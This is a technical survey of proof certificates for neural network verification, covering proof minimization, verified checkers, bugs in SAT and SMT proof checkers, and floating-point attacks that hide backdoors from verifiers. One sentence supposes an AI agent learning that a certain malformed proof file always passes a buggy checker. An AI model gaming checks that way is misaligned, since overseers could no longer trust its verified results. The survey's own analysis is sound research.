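In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues measured proof sizes for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons each. An average proof contained 302,021 vectors, each with one entry for each of the query's roughly 600 equations. If Marabou stored every entry as an eight-byte number, an average proof would take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 queries.

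### Removing lemmas that a proof does not need

Their first algorithm resembles backward checking of SAT proofs. When Marabou refutes a leaf, the algorithm finds the bounds that the Farkas vector relies on. If one of these bounds came from a lemma, it marks the lemma and examines the lemma's vector in the same way. A lemma applies only in the subtree below the point where Marabou derived it, so Marabou deletes the unmarked lemmas once it has finished that subtree. This frees memory during the search.

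The second algorithm also removes lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. In the earlier example, the left side of the combined equation x − y + 2a = 0 had a maximum of −0.5, given x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.5 and the lemma a ≤ 0. Suppose Marabou had also learned the lemma x ≤ 0.8, which lowers the maximum to −0.7. Dropping this lemma raises the maximum by only 0.2, to −0.5, which is still below 0 and so still contradicts the equation. Dropping a ≤ 0 would raise it by 4, because the original upper bound of a was 2. The algorithm drops lemmas in order of this effect, smallest first, for as long as the proof remains valid.

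A third algorithm first tries to drop lemmas that depend on many others, since those others may then become unnecessary too. The table shows its average results on the queries that all variants solved:

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Change in solving time | Change in checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 | 53,145 | +8% | −88% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | +20% | −80% |
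| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 11,550 | +10% | −78% |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 55,343 | 34,847 | −1% | −29% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | +7% | −66% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 55,067 | 10,063 | +8% | −84% |

The first algorithm achieves most of this alone. On ACAS Xu, it removed 80% of the vectors and never ran out of memory. Marabou solved 151 of the 180 queries with it, compared with 123 before and 140 with the third algorithm. Some of the saving in checking time came from new data structures, which cut checking time by 30% on ACAS Xu before the researchers removed any lemmas.

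On the CORA queries, minimization made checking faster than solving. The original proofs took 1,633 seconds to check on average, longer than the 1,278 seconds Marabou took to solve the queries. After minimization, checking took 365 seconds.

Isac and colleagues describe an order-of-magnitude reduction in proof size, but the largest reduction in their results is slightly less than sixfold. The algorithms remove only lemmas, because a proof needs every leaf. In a tree that doubles at each level, two or three more levels would cancel out even a sixfold saving.

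### Proving the property for a smaller network

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proving the property for a smaller, abstract network, because a network with fewer neurons has fewer possible splits. Their proofs have two parts. The first shows that the abstract network's possible outputs include every output of the original, and the second is a Marabou proof that the abstract network has no counterexample.

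The abstraction comes from the verifier CORA, which merges neurons with similar ranges of values. Suppose three neurons feed into an output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Within the input region, the first two are always 0 and the third lies between 0.09 and 0.11. The abstract network leaves out all three and adds an unknown number between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. Marabou can treat this number as an extra input. The checker must confirm the interval and the remaining weights but doesn't have to decide which neurons to merge.

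The algorithm first tries to verify the abstract network without producing a proof. If it finds a counterexample that is also valid for the original network, it stops. If the counterexample is valid only for the abstract network, the algorithm makes the abstraction more precise and tries again. It generates the two parts of the proof only after the abstract network is verified, so any fast verifier can do the earlier rounds.

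Merging neurons makes the bounds less precise, so a difficult property might force the algorithm to restore most of the original network. Elboher and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress. It contains proof rules and a small example but no implementation or benchmarks, so there are no measured reductions in proof size yet.

### Turning proofs into learned clauses

PICID, the verifier that combines Marabou with a SAT solver, uses proof minimization to find the splits behind each contradiction and turns them into a learned clause. Each clause comes with its own minimized proof.

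Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four competition benchmarks with networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons. They left out the largest network in one benchmark, which has 1,536 neurons. PICID clearly outperformed both a version of Marabou and an SMT solver that also produce Alethe proofs. The checker Carcara accepted more than 99.9% of PICID's proofs. PICID gave an unsound answer to one query, and the proof helped the researchers narrow down the steps where the error could have arisen.

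### A formally verified checker

Marabou's own checker is unverified C++ code that uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a replacement in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025). Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same language.

They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no values satisfy the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. The proof starts at the leaves, where the easy half of Farkas' lemma rules out a solution. At a split, any solution of the parent query also solves at least one branch, so if neither branch has a solution, the parent has none. Repeating this step up the tree proves the result for the original query.

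The new checker uses exact arithmetic because rounding can make a false proof look valid. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 is about −2.8 × 10<sup>−17</sup> instead of 0. If this were the maximum at a leaf, a floating-point checker could accept the leaf as contradictory even though a solution might exist exactly at the bounds.

Desmartin and colleagues compared average times in seconds on two sets of small networks:

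| | Vehicle collision prediction (137 ReLU neurons) | Robot navigation (32 ReLU neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Solving with Marabou | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted every proof tested, but the tests excluded the 50 proofs larger than 5 megabytes. The paper reports a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times for the Imandra checker relative to solving. The Imandra checker was roughly 8,000 times slower than Marabou's own checker on the first set and 900 times slower on the second.

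The researchers attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to lists, in which a program must step through earlier entries to reach the one it needs. Early verified checkers for SAT proofs had similar problems with data structures, which lrat_isa later overcame. Exact arithmetic may remain a burden, because clausal proofs need no calculations with fractions and so SAT checkers never had to solve that problem.

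A more serious limitation is that the correctness proof doesn't cover bound-tightening lemmas. The checker can process these lemmas, but the researchers turned them off in Marabou for these tests. They consider the lemmas key to verifying larger networks, so extending the proof to cover them may matter more than making the checker faster.

### Certificates made of exact fractions

Two papers from December 2025 propose certificates made entirely of exact fractions. In the first, *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu includes certificates that prove new inequalities as well as contradictions. For example, suppose x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, with z1 = ReLU(x1 − 3/4) and z2 = ReLU(x2 − 3/4). The sloping bounds give z1 ≤ x1/4 and z2 ≤ x2/4. Adding these to x1/4 ≤ 1/4 and x2/4 ≤ 1/4 proves z1 + z2 ≤ 1/2 without a split.

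The checker requires the coefficients to match exactly. Fast linear solvers return rounded multipliers, which usually leave small mismatches, so the verifier has to correct the multipliers first. Marabou's format tolerates small errors better because a leftover coefficient only shifts the maximum, which must stay negative.

The second paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes a design for a verifier that would produce these certificates during its search. The verifier could also merge results. For example, if one certificate shows that an output is at most 0 in one half of the input region, and another shows that it is at most 1 in the other half, then the output is at most 1 in the whole region.

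Gokavarapu tested both proposals only on small examples worked by hand. The second paper outlines experiments on competition benchmarks but reports no results, and no software accompanies it. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has yet shown how large the fractions would become on a realistic network or how often the repairs would succeed.

### Proofs from other verifiers

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduced NeuralSAT, a verifier that analyses conflicts much as a SAT solver does. The paper suggested that this analysis could also produce certificates with minimal overhead.

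Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), present a simpler format called APTP, which any verifier that splits on neurons can write. It records only the cases into which the verifier divided the problem. For a network with four hidden neurons, for example, the proof could list these cases:

- Neuron 4 is inactive.
- Neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive.
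- Neurons 4, 2 and 1 are active.
- Neurons 4 and 2 are active and neuron 1 is inactive.

Together, the cases cover every input. The file contains no weights or multipliers, so the checker has to use the optimisation program Gurobi to work out why each case is impossible. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports extending two leading verifiers to write the format and testing the checker on 400 problems with 16 networks, the largest of which had several thousand neurons. The checker significantly outperformed earlier ones.

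The checker has only 800 lines of Python, but the user also has to trust Gurobi, which is far larger and uses floating-point arithmetic. A case can leave many neurons undecided, and Gurobi may then have to split it further. The researchers suggest running several solvers to guard against errors, but the solvers can share weaknesses.

Like DRAT, APTP leaves most of the work to the checker. Another program could solve each case and record Farkas vectors, much as DRAT-trim adds hints, and an exact checker could then verify the result without trusting Gurobi. Verifiers that pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables, also have to trust the solver when they use Gurobi, because it doesn't write a checkable proof of its search.

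Binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are easier to certify because a SAT solver can handle them. Researchers have extended a SAT solver's proof format and its verified checker to support the constraints of these networks directly.

### Bound propagation on graphics processors

The fastest verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, rely heavily on bound propagation. They enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and combine these lines across the layers to bound the output. Most of the computation is large matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many subproblems at once.

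The final bound is a combination of linear inequalities, so a certificate exists in principle. But the certificate must also justify the limits on each neuron's input that make the sloping lines valid, and these limits depend on the lines in earlier layers. Isac and colleagues consider such proofs "inherently more complex" than Marabou's. With 1,000 neurons, two limits per neuron and up to 1,000 multipliers per limit, the certificate for a single subproblem could need two million numbers.

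Rounding is another obstacle, because GPUs often calculate in single precision, with about seven significant digits. If the computed bound satisfies the requirement by less than the total rounding error, an exact checker may reject the proof. The property could still be true, but the verifier would have to find a proof with a larger margin.

A verifier could save space by storing only the slopes of the lines and letting the checker repeat the propagation with exact arithmetic, but the checker would then redo much of the verifier's work, more slowly. Elboher and colleagues mention a different approach, in which developers define a verifier's propagation rules in a special language and prove them sound. This avoids a separate proof for each answer but doesn't rule out rounding errors in a particular run.

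### How large are the certified networks?

The largest networks in these experiments show how the guarantee weakens as the networks grow:

| How the answer is checked | Largest network tested |
|---|---|
| Imandra checker: exact and formally verified | 137 ReLU neurons |
| Carcara: exact but not formally verified | 1,024 neurons |
| Marabou's own checker: floating-point, not verified | 1,750 ReLU neurons |
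| APTP checker: relies on Gurobi | several thousand neurons |
| No certificate | millions of neurons |

Verifiers that don't produce certificates can therefore handle networks about a thousand times larger than the largest network verified with any of these proofs. The number of neurons is only a rough measure of difficulty, because a large network can be easy to verify over a tiny input region. Even so, the networks verified with proofs are far smaller than those used for realistic image recognition.

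### What VNN-COMP checks instead

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 VNN-COMP required a proof that no counterexample exists. The rules require evidence only from a tool that reports a violation, so a verdict of "holds" stands unless another tool refutes it.

The competition has standard formats for networks and for queries about them. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the query standard, VNN-LIB, on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025. Proofs have no standard format. Marabou's trees, PICID's Alethe proofs and APTP record different information and need different checkers.

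If the organisers made detailed, exactly checkable proofs compulsory now, they would exclude the leading tools or force their developers to switch off the fastest techniques. An optional track, like those the SAT Competition held before 2013, would be more realistic. The organisers could accept APTP proofs at first, since two fast verifiers can already write them, and later require a Farkas vector for each case.

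## What a valid certificate leaves unproved

A proof checker accepts or rejects a file. The engineer who runs it wants to know something about the world, such as whether a collision-avoidance system could steer two aircraft into each other. An accepted proof answers her question only if five other things are true:

1. The specification expresses what she wants to rule out.
2. The formula has the same meaning as the system and the specification together.
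3. The solver and the checker read the formula as she meant it.
4. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
5. The program prints "verified" only if the checker has accepted.

Tobias Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, from November 2026, found errors at each of these points. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write verified checkers for SAT, SMT and answer set solvers. A human reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. Most certificate formats have two checkers: one that the proof assistant Isabelle generates, and a faster one in Rust that the agents proved correct with the program verifier Verus.

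Verus relies on Z3, a solver that Philipp didn't want to trust. The agents therefore extended Z3 to write certificates and checked every answer that Verus had needed for the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs. Of the 3,726 queries, both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and a separate Isabelle program certified the other 16, which involved bit-vectors. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus, so the reasoning isn't circular. Checking took 22 minutes, about as long as Verus had taken to verify the same programs. However, the agents designed the certificate format for these programs, so the result doesn't show how much other code the format would cover. For answer set programs, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs of the solver clingo.

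### Specifications

The engineers who designed ACAS Xu wrote nine properties for its networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network that always advised a hard left turn would satisfy this property, and a verifier could produce a valid proof that it does.

A small mistake in a specification can have the same effect. In VNN-LIB, the query language of neural network verifiers, the user describes the bad case, so she has to negate her requirement by hand. Suppose she requires that "stop sign" get the highest of ten scores. The bad case is that at least one of the other nine scores is at least as high. If she writes that all nine are at least as high, the query becomes much harder to satisfy, and the verifier may prove that it has no solution even though the network confuses stop signs with speed limit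 signs.

Mistakes in a specification are easy to miss in a long file. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. It also notes that VNN-LIB had no formally defined meaning at the time. With higher-level languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle, users write the short version and the tool generates the queries from it.

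Published standards contain errors too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports a misplaced parenthesis in the SMT-LIB definition of a remainder operation. It also reports that the standard's text on converting bit-vectors to floating-point numbers, read literally, disagrees with Z3 on 12,867 inputs. The agents implemented the evidently intended meaning, but no checker could confirm that they had judged it correctly.

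### From the system to the formula

One way to make a translation safe is to prove it correct once. Solvers often handle bit-vector formulas by "bit-blasting", which replaces each operation with clauses about single bits. Philipp's agents proved in Isabelle that their translation produces an unsatisfiable list of clauses exactly when the original formula is unsatisfiable. A proof that the clauses are unsatisfiable therefore shows that the original formula is too. Szeider similarly proved in Lean that the clauses for his theorem about evenly spaced numbers express the mathematical statement.

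Translation validation checks each run of a translator. Verus translates a Rust program into an intermediate language, then into SMT queries. For each query, a validator recomputes what the second step should have produced and compares it with the text that Verus sent to Z3. The certificate checkers then work on exactly this text. The validator succeeded on all 3,726 queries.

The work went through six reviews and failed four of them, although the validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, an agent built a file with an oddly written symbol name that the validator and the SMT checker split up differently. Each program accepted what it had read, and together they approved a false claim. The agents changed the validator to use the checker's rules for splitting text, then compared the two programs on two million random and altered inputs and found no further disagreements.

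The translation from Rust to the intermediate language remains unchecked. Philipp knows of three bugs there that let Verus verify a false statement about an ordinary program. In these cases Z3's answer is right and its certificate is valid, but the query doesn't correctly represent what the programmer wrote.

For neural networks, the translation usually starts with an export to ONNX, a common file format. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a mathematical definition. A verifier and the software that runs the network could both follow that sentence and compute different results.

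A valid certificate also leaves an "embedding gap". A network is usually part of a larger program, which converts real quantities such as distances into the network's numerical inputs and converts its outputs back into actions. A proof about the network doesn't cover these conversions. The language introduced in *Vehicle* (2024) can pass a network's property to a proof assistant, where the user proves something about the whole system. But the proof assistant must accept the network's property without checking it. Certificates like Marabou's could remove this limitation, since a proof assistant could check them.

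### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Even if the query is right, the solver may misread it. The SMT solver Sundance did so with a short script about a whole number x, which gives these instructions:

1. Open a temporary section (the command "push").
2. Require x to be 1.
3. Close the section (the command "pop"), which discards the requirement made in it.
4. Require x to be 2.
5. Report whether x can meet the requirements.

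It can, with x = 2, because the first requirement is no longer in force.

Sundance ignored both "push" and "pop", so it combined the requirements x = 1 and x = 2, answered "unsatisfiable" and wrote a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because no number equals both 1 and 2. The checker had received only the clauses that Sundance built from its own interpretation of the script, so it could not detect that x = 1 was no longer required.

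The remedy is to check the certificate against the original input. Philipp's SMT checkers read the original script themselves, including its temporary sections. They find the assumptions that the final contradiction depends on and certify the answer only if every one is in force at the query. Here x = 1 is not in force, so the checkers reject the proof. This problem mainly affects SMT, partly because checkers for SAT proofs normally read the original formula anyway.

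Binding makes the checker's parser part of the trusted base. The parser for bit-vector queries had no second implementation to compare it with, so the agents tested it by planting 18 errors in it. Their existing tests missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have led to false verdicts, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which caught all 18 errors.

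### Bugs in checkers and solvers

Proof checkers are simpler than solvers, but *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found that three widely used ones accept "proofs" that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable:

| Checker | Formula | Accepted proof | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | (x or y), (not x or y) | empty clause without hints | it doesn't insist that the hints lead to a conflict |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | (x or not x), (not x) | empty clause with both clauses as hints | it treats the first clause as if it forced x to be true |
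| drat-trim | (x<sub>8</sub>), (not x<sub>10</sub>) | empty clause | it misreads the number 010 |

The drat-trim bug occurs only with an unusual input file. The formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the file writes the second clause as "-010". In C, a leading zero can mark an octal (base 8) number, and 010 in octal is 8. So drat-trim reads the clause as "variable 8 is false", finds a contradiction with the first clause, and accepts a proof containing only the empty clause.

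Solvers rarely write leading zeros, so this bug has probably not affected real results. The lrat-check bug does harm only if a solver makes a mistake and then writes an unjustified last step. This protection disappears if someone deliberately writes a false proof or an AI agent learns that a certain kind of file always passes.

The study also found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. In one formula given to Z3, B must be a set of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0, and the union of B with itself must have four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but Z3 in its default configuration reports that no such set exists. The answer set solver clasp, which is part of clingo, reports that one program has no answer set when it has two, and the same bug makes it report a wrong optimum for another program. Two bit-vector solvers, Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla, misread side-by-side definitions.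 None of these bugs led the verified checkers to accept a false claim.

Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Three days later, the clasp developers had fixed theirs, and the Z3 developers had closed all three reports, two with a fix. The development version of lrat-trim already rejected the bad proof. The drat-trim report had no reply yet. Somebody had reported the lrat-check bug earlier and proposed a fix.

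### The printed verdict

A checker can be proved correct and still print the wrong result. In an early version of Philipp's LRAT checker, the correctness proof covered the function that decides whether to accept a proof, but not the lines that report the decision. The agents swapped the program's two endings, so that it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Verus still accepted the altered checker as correct.

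In the repaired version, the function that prints "verified" can run only where Verus has proved the formula unsatisfiable, so Verus rejects a program with swapped endings. The few lines that write the words to the screen remain trusted.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Most neural network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. This creates a gap between the verified model and the deployed system that SAT formulas don't have, since a Boolean variable is true or false in both the formula and the chip. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of additions. In double precision, 10<sup>20</sup> + 2020 − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup> + 2020 gives 2020.

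Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding error. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory always finds an adversarial image if one exists. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just verify that the network was robust around it. Then they used MIPVerify to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the classification, and altered its pixels at random by less than a millionth, searching for a version that the network would misclassify because of rounding. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the fastest method of computing convolutions on a graphics processor, which also rounds the most.

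Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits (*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, 2021). The backdoor depends on a neuron that adds a huge number, its negative and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify adds in a different order, loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, so it treats the neuron as always off. In the deployed network, the neuron switches on whenever the top left pixel is slightly bright, and the network then reports the next digit up. Every test image therefore had an adversarial version, but MIPVerify found one for only 4.38% of them, the same share as without the backdoor.

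A certificate with an exact checker would have stopped this attack, because the 1 doesn't vanish in exact arithmetic, so no valid proof of robustness exists. It wouldn't stop the reverse attack, in which a network behaves well in exact arithmetic but badly when its calculations are rounded.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, carried out such an attack on a formally verified tool that computes with exact fractions. The tool calculates a number L that limits how quickly the network's preferred class can lose its lead as the input changes. If the lead at an image is greater than L·ε, no image within distance ε can get a different class. (In this line of work, "certificate" means that an image has passed this test, not that there is a proof file.)

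Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and changed the constants of the next layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and L stays the same. But neighbouring single-precision numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so adding the million introduces rounding errors that remain after it is cancelled. The network still classified 98.33% of handwritten digits correctly, down from 98.40%. The verified tool certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of those Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. After similar changes to two other networks, Murray refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9%) for small colour photographs.

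In ordinary networks, the same search found no false certificates at the usual distances, only at distances of about two millionths or less, which hardly matter in practice. So the danger comes mainly from networks that somebody has tampered with, and a tool that reasons in exact arithmetic can't distinguish these from ordinary networks.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead, one that exceeds L·ε plus a bound on the rounding error at every input within distance ε. It rejected all the false certificates that the attacks had found. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for three of the six networks. The last column uses additional measurements from a more precise run of the network:

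| Data | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it doesn't. The proof also assumes that the deployed software follows the usual rounding standard, but TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero.

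Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its actual rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems of this kind. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also 121 false alarms.

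Changing the network may be easier. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, and the steps are large enough, the software can round each result to the exact value. Jia and Rinard recommend this because the deployed network then computes exactly what the verifier analysed.

Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic. The verified checker by Desmartin and colleagues makes the same assumption, since its theorem states that no real numbers satisfy the query. Its exact arithmetic makes the proof more trustworthy, but the proof still doesn't account for rounding in the network that runs.

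### Inputs outside the region

A robustness proof covers a small region around one chosen input. For handwritten digits, Murray used a distance of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This allows all 784 pixels to change by about 1% each, or a single pixel to change by 30%. Moving the digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, and even one such change exceeds the limit. The proof therefore doesn't cover the same digit written slightly further to the right, or the digit in another person's handwriting.

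Cordeiro and colleagues trace this to the fact that nobody can mathematically define the set of images the network will receive. The user would like a proof for that whole set, but the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training images. Proving robustness for all possible inputs would avoid the problem, but no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because some inputs must lie on the boundary between two classes. One compromise is to require robustness only where the network is confident.

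Even inside the region, the network's answer can be wrong, because robustness only requires the answer to be the same throughout. In exact arithmetic, Murray's tool certified 46.12% of the colour photographs as robust, but only 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified. The network therefore misclassified more than a fifth of the certified photographs.

### Do certificates give false comfort?

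A buyer who reads "formally verified" in a product description will probably not ask which formula, file or arithmetic the proof was about. If she skips tests because of the label, she could be worse off than if there were no certificate.

Defenders can reply that all these gaps exist without certificates too, along with the risk that the solver is wrong. Certificates largely remove that risk and make it easier to list what must still be trusted. Philipp publishes such a list with each checker. It includes Isabelle, several compilers, Verus's translation from Rust, and roughly 13,500 lines of specifications, parsers and output code. A human has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications out of the roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote.

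A certificate lets users check a solver's answer without trusting the solver. This is a convincing argument for certificates in SAT solving and hardware verification, where a formula or circuit has an exact meaning and the solver was one of the largest things left to trust. The argument is weaker for neural networks, where users have at least as much reason to doubt that the input region contains the inputs that matter as to doubt the verifier's answer. A certificate can't settle that doubt, but developers can be open about it by stating the region, the network file and the arithmetic when they call a network "verified".
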